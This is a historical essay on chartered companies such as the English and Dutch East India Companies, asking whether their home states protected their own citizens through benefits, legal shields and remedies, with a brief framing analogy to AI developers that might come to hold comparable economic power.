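# Whether citizens are protected when companies from their own country hold sovereign-scale power: chartered companies and AI developers

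## Chartered companies and the powers they held

A chartered company was a private company that a state created by a formal grant called a charter. This gave the company exclusive rights, usually over all trade between its own country and a distant region, and often powers of government in that region. European rulers issued such charters from the mid-sixteenth century, and the British South Africa Company still governed a large part of southern Africa in the early 1920s. The most powerful chartered company, the English East India Company, began in 1600 as an association of London merchants who wanted to trade directly with Asia. Two hundred years later it collected taxes, ran courts and commanded an army in India.

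Most of the people who lived under company rule were Asians, Africans and Indigenous Americans, who had no say in the charter. The companies' own countrymen belonged to the state that had granted it, and that state could in principle restrain the company on their behalf. Today's AI developers, the companies that train and run the most capable AI models, do not levy taxes or keep armies. But if one ever came to control an economy, people in its home country would want to know whether their citizenship protected them. The chartered companies left a long record of how private firms with that much power treated their own countrymen.

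A company-state was a chartered company that governed territory and therefore taxed, judged, kept armies and made treaties. According to a review in Connections, the historian Philip Stern coined the term in work on the English East India Company. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), apply it to any trading firm whose founding charter granted powers of war, peace and rule. Their definition is broader because it includes companies that received these powers but hardly managed to use them.

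### What a ruler got for a charter

*The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) cites a count of twenty-eight English chartered companies in foreign trade between 1555 and 1640. Most held a monopoly over trade with one region. A charter cost the Crown very little, because the monopoly often covered trade that hardly existed yet and the merchants paid for the ships. In return, the monarch could tax the company's imports, borrow from it in an emergency, and rely on it for help in governing.

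The state received growing sums from the East India trade during the seventeenth century. By the early 1640s customs duties on the East India Company's trade brought in about £30,000 a year. In 1655 the company lent £50,000 to the republican government, and two years later it had a new charter. *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922) recounts that in 1698 Parliament let a rival group of merchants form a second East India company in exchange for a loan to the state of £2 million at 8 percent. The two companies began to merge in 1702.

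Rulers also had a strategic justification for granting monopolies. Ilbert argued that in the seventeenth century international law did not reach beyond a narrow zone, and that competition for trade outside it meant war. In his view, only an association strong enough to negotiate with Asian princes, discipline its own employees and drive off European rivals could survive, and no Western state could support more than one. Bogart allows that the monopoly may have been efficient under such conditions but concludes that it existed mainly because it suited the monarch. The early Stuart kings' behaviour fits Bogart's view better, since they would hardly have licensed competitors if they had believed that English trade in Asia needed one strong company. James I licensed Edward Michelborne in 1604, less than four years after the company got its charter. Charles I licensed another group in 1635 and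 became a shareholder in it, with £10,000 of stock.

### The English company's powers, in the order it got them

Elizabeth I's charter of 31 December 1600 gave the company a fifteen-year monopoly on all English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, except at ports that friendly Christian rulers already held and wished to keep closed. The company could make by-laws for its members and employees that did not conflict with English law, and enforce them with fines and imprisonment. It could also act against interlopers, merchants who traded in this area without its licence. According to the summary of the charter on British History Online, an interloper forfeited his ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the company, and was imprisoned until he gave a bond of £1,000 not to trade there again.

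This first grant allowed the company to punish only English people. The company could arm its ships for their defence, but it had no authority to govern anyone in Asia.

Fines were soon not enough to keep discipline on long voyages. James I let the company issue commissions under martial law for its ships in 1615 and for its settlements on land in 1623, on condition that a jury decided capital cases.

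Charles II's charter of 1661 gave the company much broader powers. It could now send out warships and soldiers, command its own fortresses, and make war or peace with any non-Christian people. Its governors could try everyone who lived under them in civil and criminal cases, by English law, and could seize unlicensed English traders and ship them home. The company was slow to use these powers. At Madras, then its chief settlement in India, the governor and council did not begin to sit as a high court under the charter until 1678.

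The company next acquired territory when Charles II granted it the port and island of Bombay, which he had received from Portugal as part of his wife's dowry, for a rent of £10 a year. Ilbert dates the grant to 1669; the *Indian Antiquary* (volume 11) gives 27 March 1668. The grant included the right to make laws for the island's inhabitants and to use force against invaders. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, a study of the records of 16,740 company meetings, notes that the Bombay charter was the first to mention sovereignty.

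In 1677 (October 1676 according to the *Indian Antiquary*), the king let the company mint rupees and smaller coins at Bombay that were valid in the East Indies but not in England. A charter of 1683 added a general power to raise armies and declare war on the "heathen nations" within the company's area, though the Crown kept the right to step in and make war or peace itself.

In 1757 the company's forces under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company its last and largest power, the diwani, which was the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. Because no English king or parliament had granted this right, there was room for a long argument about who in London could take it away. By Srivastava's figures, the company now taxed 10 million people, twice the population of England. Clive put the number at 20 million when he spoke to Parliament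 in 1769, and said the company drew between five and six million pounds a year and kept an army of 50,000 men.

### Five months from London

Srivastava writes that the company ruled one-fifth of the world by 1800. That figure is high even as a share of the world's people, because much of India was not yet under company rule, and it cannot refer to land, since the whole Indian subcontinent makes up only about 3 percent of the earth's land surface. The size of the company's army is easier to establish. Linda Colley, reviewing *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) in the *London Review of Books*, puts it at a quarter of a million men by 1815. Before 1750 the company had rarely had more than a thousand troops in India.

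A ship needed about five months to get from England to India, so a question and its answer took ten. In that time, a major war could begin and the two sides could agree on peace terms. The directors met three times a week in London, but they could not steer events that they would hear about half a year late. They could, however, choose the men who went out, and Srivastava shows that they fought harder for the right to appoint them than for almost anything else. The Dutch had the same problem. One Dutch company official in Asia observed that the gentlemen at home decided things as they saw fit, then remarked, "We do things here as we best understand and decide them."

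### The Dutch company

The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, chartered the Dutch East India Company (VOC) on 20 March 1602. The Dutch were then fighting Spain for independence, and the Spanish king also ruled Portugal, whose ships and forts dominated the sea route to Asia. Dutch trade in Asia was therefore part of the war, and the historian William Hunter, in *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*, described the VOC's basis as "quasi-national" for that reason.

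The English merchants had organised themselves and then petitioned for a charter. According to *The Rise of the Company-State*, Dutch state officials compelled several smaller trading companies to merge, though the charter's own preamble describes an agreement reached after various discussions. The VOC also started with far more power. A single passage of its charter, as given in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009), allows it to make contracts with princes, build forts, appoint governors and judges, and keep soldiers. The English company did not receive most of these powers for some sixty years. It is less clear whether it could lawfully make war before then. *The Rise of the Company-State* contrasts its first charter with the explicit war powers of the Dutch, while Srivastava reads that charter as permission to wage war using the Crown's ships.

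With the power came ties to the state that the English company did not have:

- The VOC made its treaties in the name of the States General.
- Its governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company, and the company had to submit the appointments of governors and officers for approval.
- When the company had to replace a director, the provincial authorities chose the successor from three names that the remaining directors put forward.
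- If the board of seventeen could not agree on an important matter, the States General decided it.

The Dutch state was also an investor in the VOC. The company paid 25,000 pounds (a Dutch unit of 40 groats, not sterling) for its licence, and the States General put the money back into the company and shared in the profit and risk. But the state still needed the company's consent to use its ships, cannon or ammunition.

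The VOC set up its Asian headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, in 1619, and by 1650 it had 150 ships and 15,000 men. It was violent despite its close ties to the state. It exterminated the inhabitants of the Banda Islands, and its men tortured and beheaded agents of the English company on Ambon in the 1620s.

### Four other companies

Charles II established the Royal African Company in 1672. It traded in enslaved people from forts on the West African coast. The company depended on local rulers there for protection, and six in ten of the men it sent out died within a year. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, bought furs from Cree and other Indigenous hunters in what is now Canada. By the 1860s it had nominal authority over a twelfth of the world's land, where about 13,000 white settlers lived.

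The other two date from the late nineteenth century, when European governments revived the chartered company for the partition of Africa. The Royal Niger Company received its charter in 1886 and governed territory along the lower Niger, in present-day Nigeria, until the British government took over in 1900. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, chartered in 1889, conquered and ruled what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia.

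### What counts as sovereign-scale power

A charter is a poor guide to how much power a company really had. The Royal African Company was one of Phillips and Sharman's company-states, yet in 1727 the kingdom of Dahomey simply threw it out of its fort at Whydah. A better measure looks at what a company does and at whether people can get away from it. Sovereign-scale power is power over at least one of the following, large enough that people can no more avoid it than they can avoid a government:

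- **revenue**: taxes or charges that they cannot refuse
- **money**: the currency that they have to use
- **force**: soldiers or police
- **law**: the rules they live under and the courts that judge them
- **essential supply**: food or another necessity that they cannot get elsewhere

The English East India Company clearly held sovereign-scale power in Bengal after 1765. A Bengali farmer could not choose another tax collector, and the company had a large army to back the one he had. The company also had the right to coin money, and by the mid-1770s its governor, Warren Hastings, had set up a revenue board and two courts. It had no such power over a London shopkeeper at the time. He paid the monopoly's price for pepper, but he could do without pepper, and the company could not tax him or put him on trial.

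The Levant Company is a useful contrast to the East India Company because the two were so alike at the start. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1581 with a monopoly over English trade with the Ottoman Empire, and in 1600 Thomas Smythe was governor of both companies. The Levant Company was a large business, and its trade was often dangerous. In 1590 ten of its ships fought their way past twelve Spanish warships at the Straits of Gibraltar, and in one year it paid the corsairs of the Barbary coast £2,000 to leave it alone. But it ruled no land and raised no taxes from Ottoman subjects, and its members each traded with their own capital. An Ottoman silk merchant who disliked the English terms could sell to the French or the Venetians. English merchants who wanted to join eventually could, because Parliament forced the company to admit them, so cheaply that membership was worth almost nothing. Ilbert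 thought the Levant Company might have built an empire out of Ottoman lands, as the East India Company did out of Mughal ones, had history gone differently. Instead it shrank, and it dissolved in 1825.

A company can meet the definition without holding land overseas. The Mississippi Company in France and the South Sea Company in Britain, whose shares both crashed in 1720, mattered because of their role in public finance at home.

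| Company | Home state | Charter | Where its power lay | End of that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levant Company | England | 1581 | English trade with the Ottoman Empire; no territory | Dissolved 1825 |
| English East India Company | England, later Britain | 1600 | India: Bombay from 1668 or 1669, Bengal's taxes from 1765 | Rule ended 1858; dissolved 1874 |
| Dutch East India Company (VOC) | Dutch Republic | 1602 | Java, the Spice Islands, Ceylon | Dissolved in the 1790s |
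| Hudson's Bay Company | England, later Britain | 1670 | Northern North America | Gave up its territory 1869–70 |
| Royal African Company | England, later Britain | 1672 | Forts on the West African coast | Dissolved 1752 |
| South Sea Company | Britain | 1711 | British public debt | Crash of 1720 |
| Mississippi Company | France | 1717 | French public finance; Louisiana | Crash of 1720 |
| Royal Niger Company | Britain | 1886 | Lower Niger | 1900 |
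| British South Africa Company | Britain | 1889 | Present-day Zimbabwe and Zambia | 1923–24 |

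## The argument that a home state protects its citizens

In 1770 a London shopkeeper was a subject of the same king as the directors of the East India Company, while a Bengali farmer who paid the company's taxes was not. Because of this status, the shopkeeper might have gained from what the company did, had legal protection against harm by the company, or obtained redress if it harmed him anyway.

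### Benefit, shield and remedy

A benefit is a material gain, such as cheaper goods, dividends or lower taxes. In 1767 the British government claimed that the revenues of Bengal belonged to the Crown, and the East India Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year to settle the matter. Adam Smith records in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, with additions in 1784) that by 1773 the company had fallen behind on the payments and was asking to be released from them. While the company paid, taxpayers gained to the extent that ministers would otherwise have raised the money from them, but the payments did not limit what the company could do to anyone.

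A home state can protect its citizens by preventing a company from harming them. In 1750 Parliament set up a new company of merchants to take over the West African forts from the failing Royal African Company. The law forbade the new company to trade on its own account, borrow under its seal, or restrain the trade of any British subject who paid an entry fee of forty shillings. The protection was imperfect. The committee that ran the company consisted of merchants, and Adam Smith thought the officers in the forts, who depended on the committee, probably favoured its members' cargoes. In 1765, after suspicions of a monopoly, Parliament took a long stretch of the coast away from the company.

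Under an act of 1753, any seven members of the Levant Company who objected to a new by-law could seek redress after it was passed by appealing to the Board of Trade, a government body, within twelve months. Adam Smith doubted that a year was always long enough to discover a by-law's effects. He also pointed out that such companies aimed most of their by-laws at keeping new people out, and merchants who were not yet members could not appeal.

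### Which countrymen, and compared with whom

The East India Company's countrymen included its shareholders, the people who bought its goods, rival merchants, weavers, taxpayers, sailors and settlers. What helped some of them often hurt others. After 1698 two East India companies and a few private traders competed for the same business. In 1730 the merged company, fighting a proposal to reopen the trade, called those years a disaster and said competition had pushed prices up in India and down in England until nobody could make a profit. Adam Smith considered these effects good, describing them as "the cheapness of consumption and the encouragement given to production".

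The silk trade divided people in the same way. *The Public Rivalry between Regulated and Joint Stock Corporations* (Pettigrew and Stein, 2016) describes how the East India Company's silk from Bengal undercut the Persian silk that Levant Company merchants bought in Ottoman ports. English silk weavers could use cheap raw silk, but finished Indian cloth competed with their own. In the 1620s more than half of the Levant Company's directors also sat on the East India Company's board, so many of the same men had a stake in both companies. By the 1690s the share had fallen to 15 percent, and eight people held over a quarter of the East India Company's stock.

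A sailor earned wages from the company but lived under its martial law on the voyage. A taxpayer who never bought pepper might still have to pay for a war that began over trade. The claim that the company was good for the English therefore means little unless it specifies which English people.

The argument also needs a standard of comparison. One possibility is how the company's foreign subjects fared, and by that standard nearly everyone in Britain did well. Company officials could not tell farmers in Britain what to grow, but Smith reports in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* that heads of the company's trading stations in Bengal had ordered peasants to plough up poppies and sow grain, or the reverse, depending on how the heads stood to profit from opium.

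The other baseline is life without the company, which is harder to judge because something else would have taken its place. English merchants might have traded freely, or English buyers might have bought their pepper from the Dutch. Smith noted that the Portuguese had kept up their Asian trade for more than a century without an exclusive company. He conceded that Sweden and Denmark would probably never have sent a ship to Asia without one, but thought they would have done better to buy from other nations, even at a higher price. A Londoner who overpaid for pepper was much luckier than a farmer in Bengal, but might still have been better off if the company had never existed.

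### Five premises

The argument for relying on the home state is that a company needs something from the state, which can threaten to withhold it if the company harms the state's own citizens. This works only if five premises hold. If any of them fails, citizens may still get benefits that do not depend on government oversight, such as cheap goods, but they cannot count on protection from harm or a remedy for it.

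*Dependence* means that the firm needs something only the home state can give. The East India Company needed its monopoly of the English trade, and Bogart points out that Elizabeth's charter let the Crown cancel its privileges at two years' notice. The same threat would have had little force against the Hudson's Bay Company. Parliament had never confirmed its monopoly, yet according to Smith, no private merchant had ever tried to compete. Ice limited ships to six or eight weeks in the bay, and only a company with people already there could have a cargo of furs waiting.

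The argument also requires *knowledge*: the state must be able to find out what the firm does. The African company of 1750 had to account each year for the roughly £13,000 that Parliament gave it for its forts. Its accounts went first to an Exchequer official who, Smith remarked, was unlikely to know what a fort should cost, and then to Parliament, which paid little attention even to the spending of millions. Naval officers could inspect the forts and report to the Admiralty, but the Admiralty had no authority over the company's committee. Critics accused the committee of shipping out bricks and stone so bad that builders had to rebuild the repaired walls from the foundations.

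*Independence* requires that the people who decide are not beholden to the firm. Thomas Smythe, the East India Company's first governor, also collected revenue for James I and served as his ambassador to Russia. In 1620 the king ordered the company to pay £20,000 to him and his favourite, the Duke of Buckingham, for ships captured from the Portuguese. In 1628 Charles I proposed a much closer tie, asking for a fifth of the company's stock and profits in return for royal protection. The company refused. It had turned down a similar offer from James, saying there could be no partnership with a king. If it had accepted Charles's proposal, he would have lost money whenever he restrained the company.

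The state also needs *capacity*, meaning that it can restrain or replace the firm without losing more than it can bear. A firm can depend most on the state at the same time as its collapse would be most expensive. In 1773 the East India Company owed money to the Treasury, the customs and the Bank of England, and it asked the government for a loan of £1.4 million to escape bankruptcy. It had never depended more on the state, but the state was also one of its creditors, so ministers could not let it collapse without a loss to the public.

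Even a state with all these advantages may use them for itself. *Answerability* means that the state uses its power over the firm to benefit ordinary citizens, and not only to raise revenue or help favoured groups. Charles I had power over the East India Company. He raised the customs duties on its pepper by 70 percent in 1636, and in 1641 he took its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan. According to Bogart's figures, the company never recovered about half of the loan. None of this helped English people who bought pepper, and the higher duty probably made it more expensive. Most of them had no vote, and the king had less reason to worry about them than about the merchants who could lend him money. Parliament sometimes acted for people who could not vote, as when Edmund Burke led the prosecution of Warren Hastings over his rule in India.

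### Protection by distance

A simpler explanation for the London shopkeeper's safety is that the company's soldiers were in Bengal. If this protection by distance is the full explanation, home nationals were safe only because the company used its coercive power elsewhere, and they owed little of that safety to their government.

The treatment of English merchants overseas can help separate the two explanations. A merchant in Bombay or on the African coast should have kept much of his protection if it came from his home state, but lost most of it if it came from his distance from company rule. The charters of Charles II's reign favour the second explanation. They allowed the East India Company and the Royal African Company to try English interlopers in company courts abroad, and the East India Company could use martial law on people who lived in its settlements. Pettigrew and Stein call these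 courts the high-water mark of corporate power. However, the charters don't show how often the companies used these powers. Comparing English and Indian residents of the same settlement would be a better test. If the English had juries or appeals to London that their Indian neighbours lacked, their nationality gave them some protection even there.

Conflicts inside England are also useful evidence, because distance cannot explain why a company failed to get its way in London. In 1685, in *East India Company v. Sandys*, an English court upheld the East India Company's monopoly against interlopers. After the revolution of 1688, the African trade became open to all English subjects, although by Smith's account the Royal African Company went on persecuting private traders for some time. Parliament later confirmed the East India Company's exclusive privilege, however. Pettigrew and Van Cleve's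 *Parting Companies* also finds that the revolution affected the two monopolies very differently when they came before the courts. Both companies had forts thousands of miles away, so decisions at home made the difference. But the winners in the African dispute were merchants who wanted to enter the trade themselves, and their success does not prove that Parliament would have done the same for a shopkeeper.

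Law may also have helped keep the company's power away from home, since its charters confined its wars to non-Christian peoples and its coins to the East Indies. A state that permits violence only abroad gives its citizens at home some protection. But such limits are weak evidence of protection if the company never had a reason to break them. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a company tried to use its power at home, or had a strong motive to, and the state could stop it.

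### The company as merchant and as sovereign

Smith argued that the company damaged the country it governed because its interests as sovereign and as merchant conflicted in Bengal. As sovereign, it lived mainly on a land tax, so its revenue grew when the country produced more. It should therefore have wanted high prices for Indian goods, low prices for European goods, and as many buyers and sellers as possible. As a merchant, it wanted to buy Indian goods cheaply, sell European goods at high prices, and keep competitors out.

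Smith believed that a company's interests as a merchant would usually prevail over its interests as a ruler, because traders still thought of government as a sideline after they had acquired a country. He called this "a strange absurdity". It may have been less absurd than he thought, at least in the short run. Suppose the company takes a third of a farmer's income in tax and also buys his silk. If it forces the price down by £3, it gains £3 as a merchant and loses £1 in tax. The policy becomes foolish only if the farmer later responds by producing less. The company could then lose a lot of revenue, because it taxed the whole country's produce but exported only part of it.

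The company's employees had even less reason for restraint. They traded on their own account in many more goods than the company did, including food and other necessities inside Bengal, and they planned to go home. Smith wrote that an official who had left with his fortune would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. He blamed the system rather than the men, and thought their critics would probably have behaved no better in their place. His evidence for particular abuses was partly hearsay. He introduced the story about the poppies with "I am well assured", and his account of the Dutch burning surplus spices was based on what people said.

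In Britain the company was only a merchant. It did not tax British incomes, so it lacked a sovereign's interest in British prosperity, which could have restrained its interest in high prices. Smith distinguished its monopoly from those that European states held over trade with their American colonies, which mainly shut out foreigners. Exclusive East India companies, he argued, worked "against the very nation which erects them". Their countrymen were shut out of the trade and paid for the companies' extra profits, as well as for the waste and fraud that went with such large businesses. Shareholders did not necessarily benefit either, since in Smith's view mismanagement seldom left them with more than the ordinary rate of profit.

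This reasoning does not show that a company would be kinder to its own countrymen. Smith concluded that exclusive companies were "more or less inconvenient" to their home countries and "destructive" to the countries they governed. The difference was the company's power to govern, which fits the view that citizens were protected by distance better than the view that their home state protected them.

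### Who would pay for the forts?

Defenders of the monopoly replied reasonably that somebody had to pay for protection. A fort or an armed convoy helped every English merchant in the area, including those who had contributed nothing. If anyone could benefit for free, each merchant would wait for the others to pay. A monopoly solved the problem by reserving the profits of the trade for the company that bore the cost.

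Competition with the Dutch made this argument more persuasive. In 1641 the merchant Henry Robinson called for an English corporation powerful enough to plant colonies and resist Dutch expansion in Asia. About a decade later George Gardyner agreed that it was madness to send goods to some countries without fortifications, but he complained that the English companies had used their monopolies to enrich their members while the Dutch gained whole provinces. His complaint shows that the argument justifies a monopoly only if the company really spends the proceeds on defence.

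Smith accepted some of this. He thought joint-stock companies, whose investors pooled their capital, were better suited to running forts than regulated companies such as the Levant Company, whose members each traded with their own money. The directors of a regulated company might even profit if the general trade declined, because they would have fewer competitors. He also accepted that merchants who opened a dangerous new trade at their own expense might deserve a monopoly for some years, as an inventor does. After that, he argued, the government should buy the forts and open the trade to everyone. It could pay for the forts with a moderate tax on that trade.

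In a broadsheet of the early 1670s, supporters of the Levant Company dismissed the "plausible Pretence of maintaining of Forts" and argued that, after nearly a century of trade, English merchants knew local customs well enough to do without forts. Pettigrew and Stein note that interlopers did trade with Asian and African merchants and rulers. But the East India Company's lawyers argued in 1685 that English trade in Asia rested on arrangements the company had made. If so, the interlopers' success depended partly on the company's spending. The Levant Company was also an imperfect model, because its members traded under privileges granted by a strong Ottoman state.

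West Africa offers a rough test of other ways to pay for forts. From 1698, private traders there paid a 10 percent duty on most of their trade to help fund the Royal African Company's forts. The company still could not compete with them, and by 1730 it could no longer maintain the forts, so Parliament gave it £10,000 a year. Forts could evidently survive without a monopoly, though the complaints about bricks suggest that public money did not guarantee good ones. Public funding also moved the cost from buyers of the goods to taxpayers in general.

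Economic historians still disagree about whether the companies were efficient enough to earn their privileges. In *Giants of an Earlier Capitalism*, first published in 1988, Carlos and Nicholas (2010) compare them to modern multinationals, with salaried managers coordinating business over long distances. In *Efficient Transactors or Rent-Seeking Monopolists?*, Jones and Ville (1996) reply that there is no specific evidence that companies organised this way had lower costs than individual traders.

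A national monopoly could also help its home country at a foreign rival's expense. Irwin (1991), in *Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy*, studied the Anglo-Dutch contest for the East India trade using data from around 1620. When a few large companies share a market, one that can commit to a large volume of trade leads its rivals to trade less and takes some of their profit. Irwin found that the incentives the Dutch charter gave managers allowed the VOC to make such a commitment. But the gain went first to the company, and Dutch households that owned no shares would benefit only through wages, lower prices or lower taxes.

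## What British and Dutch households gained and paid

Many more people bought the companies' goods than owned their shares. By 1800 even poor people in England often drank tea, and working-class households spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on tea, sugar and coffee. Yet most measures of real wages suggest that English people then lived no better than their ancestors in the Middle Ages. Hersh and Voth (2022), in *Sweet Diversity*, argue that these measures miss much of the improvement because they track the prices of familiar goods such as bread and beer and leave out the benefit of new ones. They estimate that the gain from colonial goods may have been worth 10 percent of income or more, depending on the assumptions.

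### What tea and sugar were worth

Hersh and Voth estimate how much income English consumers could have given up around 1800 and still been as well off as people without tea, sugar or coffee. Their first method uses only the share of spending that goes on the new good and its price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The gain is roughly half the share divided by the elasticity. Suppose a family spends 4 percent of its money on tea, and buys half a percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. Having tea is then worth about 4 percent of its income, beyond what it pays for the tea. If the family bought 2 percent less, the gain would be only 1 percent, because people who give up tea so readily would not miss it much.

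By this method, the three goods together were worth 10 to 14 percent of income. The second method follows prices and consumption over two centuries, during which tea became 91 percent cheaper relative to other goods. It gives a total of 7 to 9 percent, with sugar at 4 to 5.7 percent, tea at about 3 percent and coffee at about 0.5 percent. It assumes that people's taste for these goods stayed the same, although they probably grew used to them, and the model fitted the sugar data poorly. Import records also leave out smuggled tea. The exact size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but it was probably large, because the total would fall to 3 percent only if demand had been much more sensitive to price than in any of the historical or modern estimates that Hersh and Voth collected.

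The East India Company was responsible for only a small part of this gain. Enslaved people grew most of the sugar on Caribbean plantations, and private merchants shipped it to England. That leaves tea, at about 3 percent of income, but this figure overstates the company's contribution because British people would have had some tea without it. Dutch, Danish, Swedish and French companies also imported tea, and British people drank much of it.

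### The price of tea

In 1766 bohea, a cheap black tea, sold for 3 shillings a pound before tax at the English company's London auctions. In Holland it sold for 1 shilling 11 pence (a shilling was twelve pence), according to *Tea*, a history of the drink in the years around the American Revolution. The company had higher shipping costs than its rivals, and British taxes could then more than double the price.

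Smugglers profited from this. Between 1765 and 1774 the company sold about 6.8 million pounds of tea a year for use in Britain, and smugglers brought in another 4 to 6 million. Crews on the company's own ships supplied some of the smuggled tea by unloading it in Ireland, France or the Channel Islands before they reached London. Households could therefore avoid the monopoly's price by illegally buying smuggled tea. The trade was also violent. In Wells, smugglers recovering a seized cargo beat out a supervisor's eye.

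Smugglers put some competitive pressure on the company. Parliament cut the tax in 1767, and bohea tea fell to 2 shillings 1 penny at the London auctions, only three pence more than in Amsterdam. That was still not cheap enough to win back the market, and by 1773 the company had 17 million pounds of unsold tea.

In 1784 William Pitt's government reduced the tax much further, from about 119 percent of the tea's value to 12.5 percent. Parliament made up for the lost revenue with a tax on windows, and the law became known as the Commutation Act because it exchanged one tax for another. *Tea and Tea-Trade*, an article in the 1860 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, reports that between the three years before the change and the three years after it, legal sales rose from 5.7 million pounds a year to 16 million, while the revenue from tea fell from about £700,000 to £318,426. Consumption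 rose less than legal sales, because people had already been drinking at least 13 million pounds a year, most of it smuggled. A family that had always bought from smugglers gained little from the lower tax on tea and might now have to pay the tax on windows.

The company gained a great deal because the act took away most of its illegal competition. To protect buyers, Parliament barred the company from setting opening prices at auction above its costs, but the company calculated those costs itself. It valued the tael, the Chinese unit of silver in which it recorded its purchases, at 6 shillings 8 pence. John Crawfurd, who represented the inhabitants of Calcutta in London, put the true rate at about 6 shillings. He calculated that the difference had added £846,502 to the opening prices over four years from 1819. By 1819 the tax had also risen back to between 96 and 100 percent.

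Crawfurd gave his figures to a House of Commons committee in 1830. *China Trade*, Buckton's 1831 digest of the evidence, also records Crawfurd's finding that tea in London cost about 75 percent more than in New York or Amsterdam, before duty. The company had sold 30.3 million pounds of tea in a year for £3.53 million. Another witness, Robert Rickards, estimated that private merchants could have supplied it for £2.27 million and still made a good profit. The difference of £1.26 million was about a shilling a year for each person in the United Kingdom. Rickards put the total cost to the public at £2.59 million because he included the extra duty that buyers paid on the higher price. That duty went to the Treasury, so it was a loss to tea drinkers but not to the country as a whole.

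Most of these critics wanted to end the monopoly. Rickards's firm was an agent in the China trade, and Buckton was secretary of a Hull committee concerned with the trade. Eyles argues in *Abolition of the East India Company's monopoly, 1833* that the campaigners in the ports and industrial towns never really understood how the trade at Canton worked. Joshua Bates, a partner in Baring Brothers, put the yearly cost to the public at £1.5 million or more, but said that better quality explained part of the company's higher price. James Melvill, the company's auditor, told the committee that the company made only 6 percent a year on its main black tea, after interest. His figures for the previous ten years suggest a larger profit, since tea that had cost £25.7 million sold for £36 million.

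Historians have not settled whether the monopoly raised tea prices. The Canadian Book Review Annual, reviewing Hoh-cheung and Lorna Mui's study of the tea monopoly, found it hard to reconcile the company's average net profit of 25 percent with the claim that London's tea buyers controlled the price. Imports and prices after the monopoly ended in April 1834 support the critics. Imports were 38 percent higher in 1835 than in 1833, and the wholesale price of congou, the most common black tea, fell from 2 shillings 2½ pence in 1833 to 1 shilling 5 pence in 1845. British merchants also gained access to more Chinese ports in the 1840s, so the end of the monopoly may not explain the whole fall in price.

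Dutch households could buy much the same goods with less tax on them. In the 1770s about 40 percent of the VOC's imports by value, worth some 7 to 8 million guilders a year, stayed in the Netherlands, and even poor people in Amsterdam drank tea. The VOC's tea trade was most profitable after 1757, when a committee in Amsterdam took it over from Batavia and sent ships directly to Canton, as *The Dutch East India Company's tea trade with China, 1757-1781* describes. Hersh and Voth measured only English consumption, so the size of the Dutch gain is unknown.

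### Weavers and provincial merchants

In the 1670s the English woollen industry, which competed with Asian cloth, joined the Levant Company and a group of unlicensed traders in a campaign against the East India Company. Charles II confirmed the company's privileges. Bogart links this decision to royal finances, as the company lent the king £150,000 in 1676 and 1678.

Parliament was more sympathetic to the weavers. Calicoes, the printed cottons that the company imported from India, had become fashionable for dresses and furnishings, and in 1697 London silk weavers attacked the company's headquarters. An act of 1700 banned people in England from wearing or using most printed calicoes and Asian silks. The company could still import them for sale abroad and sell plain white cotton at home. English printers bought the plain cloth and decorated it themselves, so the weavers had a new competitor.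 They rioted again in 1719 and tore calico dresses off women in the streets. In 1721 Parliament banned most printed calico, wherever it was printed, with a fine of £5 for anyone who wore it. Most of this ban lasted until 1774.

The Calico Acts are strong evidence that a state could limit what its own company did at home, since the company wanted to sell calico in London and Parliament stopped it. Most weavers could not vote, but landowners who sold wool could, and they also wanted the acts. The acts protected producers but kept cheap cotton clothing from people who wanted to buy it. They also took customers away from weavers in India, who had no representation in Parliament.

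Merchants outside London waited much longer. In 1730 traders from Bristol and Liverpool joined a group of Londoners in proposing a new company that would license anyone to trade with Asia for a fee. The Commons rejected the plan by 223 votes to 138. The existing company paid the government £200,000 and kept its monopoly. In the early 1790s Liverpool merchants wanted to ship goods to India from their own port, and Manchester manufacturers wanted to export cotton cloth there more cheaply. Parliament guaranteed them 3,000 tons of space a year on the company's ships, a small part of the total. They did not get open trade with India until 1813, after a much larger campaign.

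### Taxpayers

By Bogart's figures, customs duties on the company's trade averaged £833,814 a year in 1769 and 1770, or 7.5 percent of total government revenue of £11,179,604. The company had also agreed to pay £400,000 a year from 1767, separately from the customs duties. Bogart does not make clear whether his revenue total includes this payment. The duties and the payment together made up 11.0 percent of revenue if it does and 10.7 percent if it does not.

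When Parliament cut the tea tax in 1767, it required the company to make good any revenue the Treasury lost, and the company ended up owing about £300,000. The customs figure may include some of this money, which would make the share from ordinary duties slightly lower. If the company paid in equal instalments over five years, the difference would be at most about half a percentage point.

The customs revenue was partly a tax on the people the trade was supposed to benefit. Importers try to recover duties through their prices, so British buyers of tea, silk and pepper probably paid most of the £833,814. Spread over about 8 million people, that was some two shillings each a year. The government could have taxed the same goods if other merchants had imported them, but collecting the duty was easier when one company landed everything in London. By 1810 tea supplied 96 percent of the customs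 revenue from the company's trade.

The £400,000 a year was a more genuine gain for British taxpayers, worth up to about a shilling a head, but the company paid it for only a few years. In 1781 it agreed to a single payment of another £400,000 but did not pay all of it. A law of 1793 required it to repay £500,000 a year of its debts to the government, after paying its shareholders a 10 percent dividend, but the government received little of that money.

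The company may also have helped Britain in ways that do not appear in the tax accounts. In *India's contribution to the British balance of payments, 1757-1812*, Cuenca Esteban (2006) argues that the company's regulated monopoly served the national interest during the wars with France better than its critics recognised. Wealth from India made it easier for Britain to pay for its spending abroad. This probably helped most people in Britain a little during the wars, but nobody can say how much any particular household gained.

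### Shareholders

In the later eighteenth century, a few thousand people held East India Company stock, many of them in or near London. In 1820–21, stockholders received £632,251 in dividends, or about 10.5 percent of the stock's face value. New investors earned a lower return because they had to pay more than twice the face value for the stock. Parliament sometimes limited the dividend, and from 1781 the government was to receive three-quarters of any profits paid out above 8 percent.

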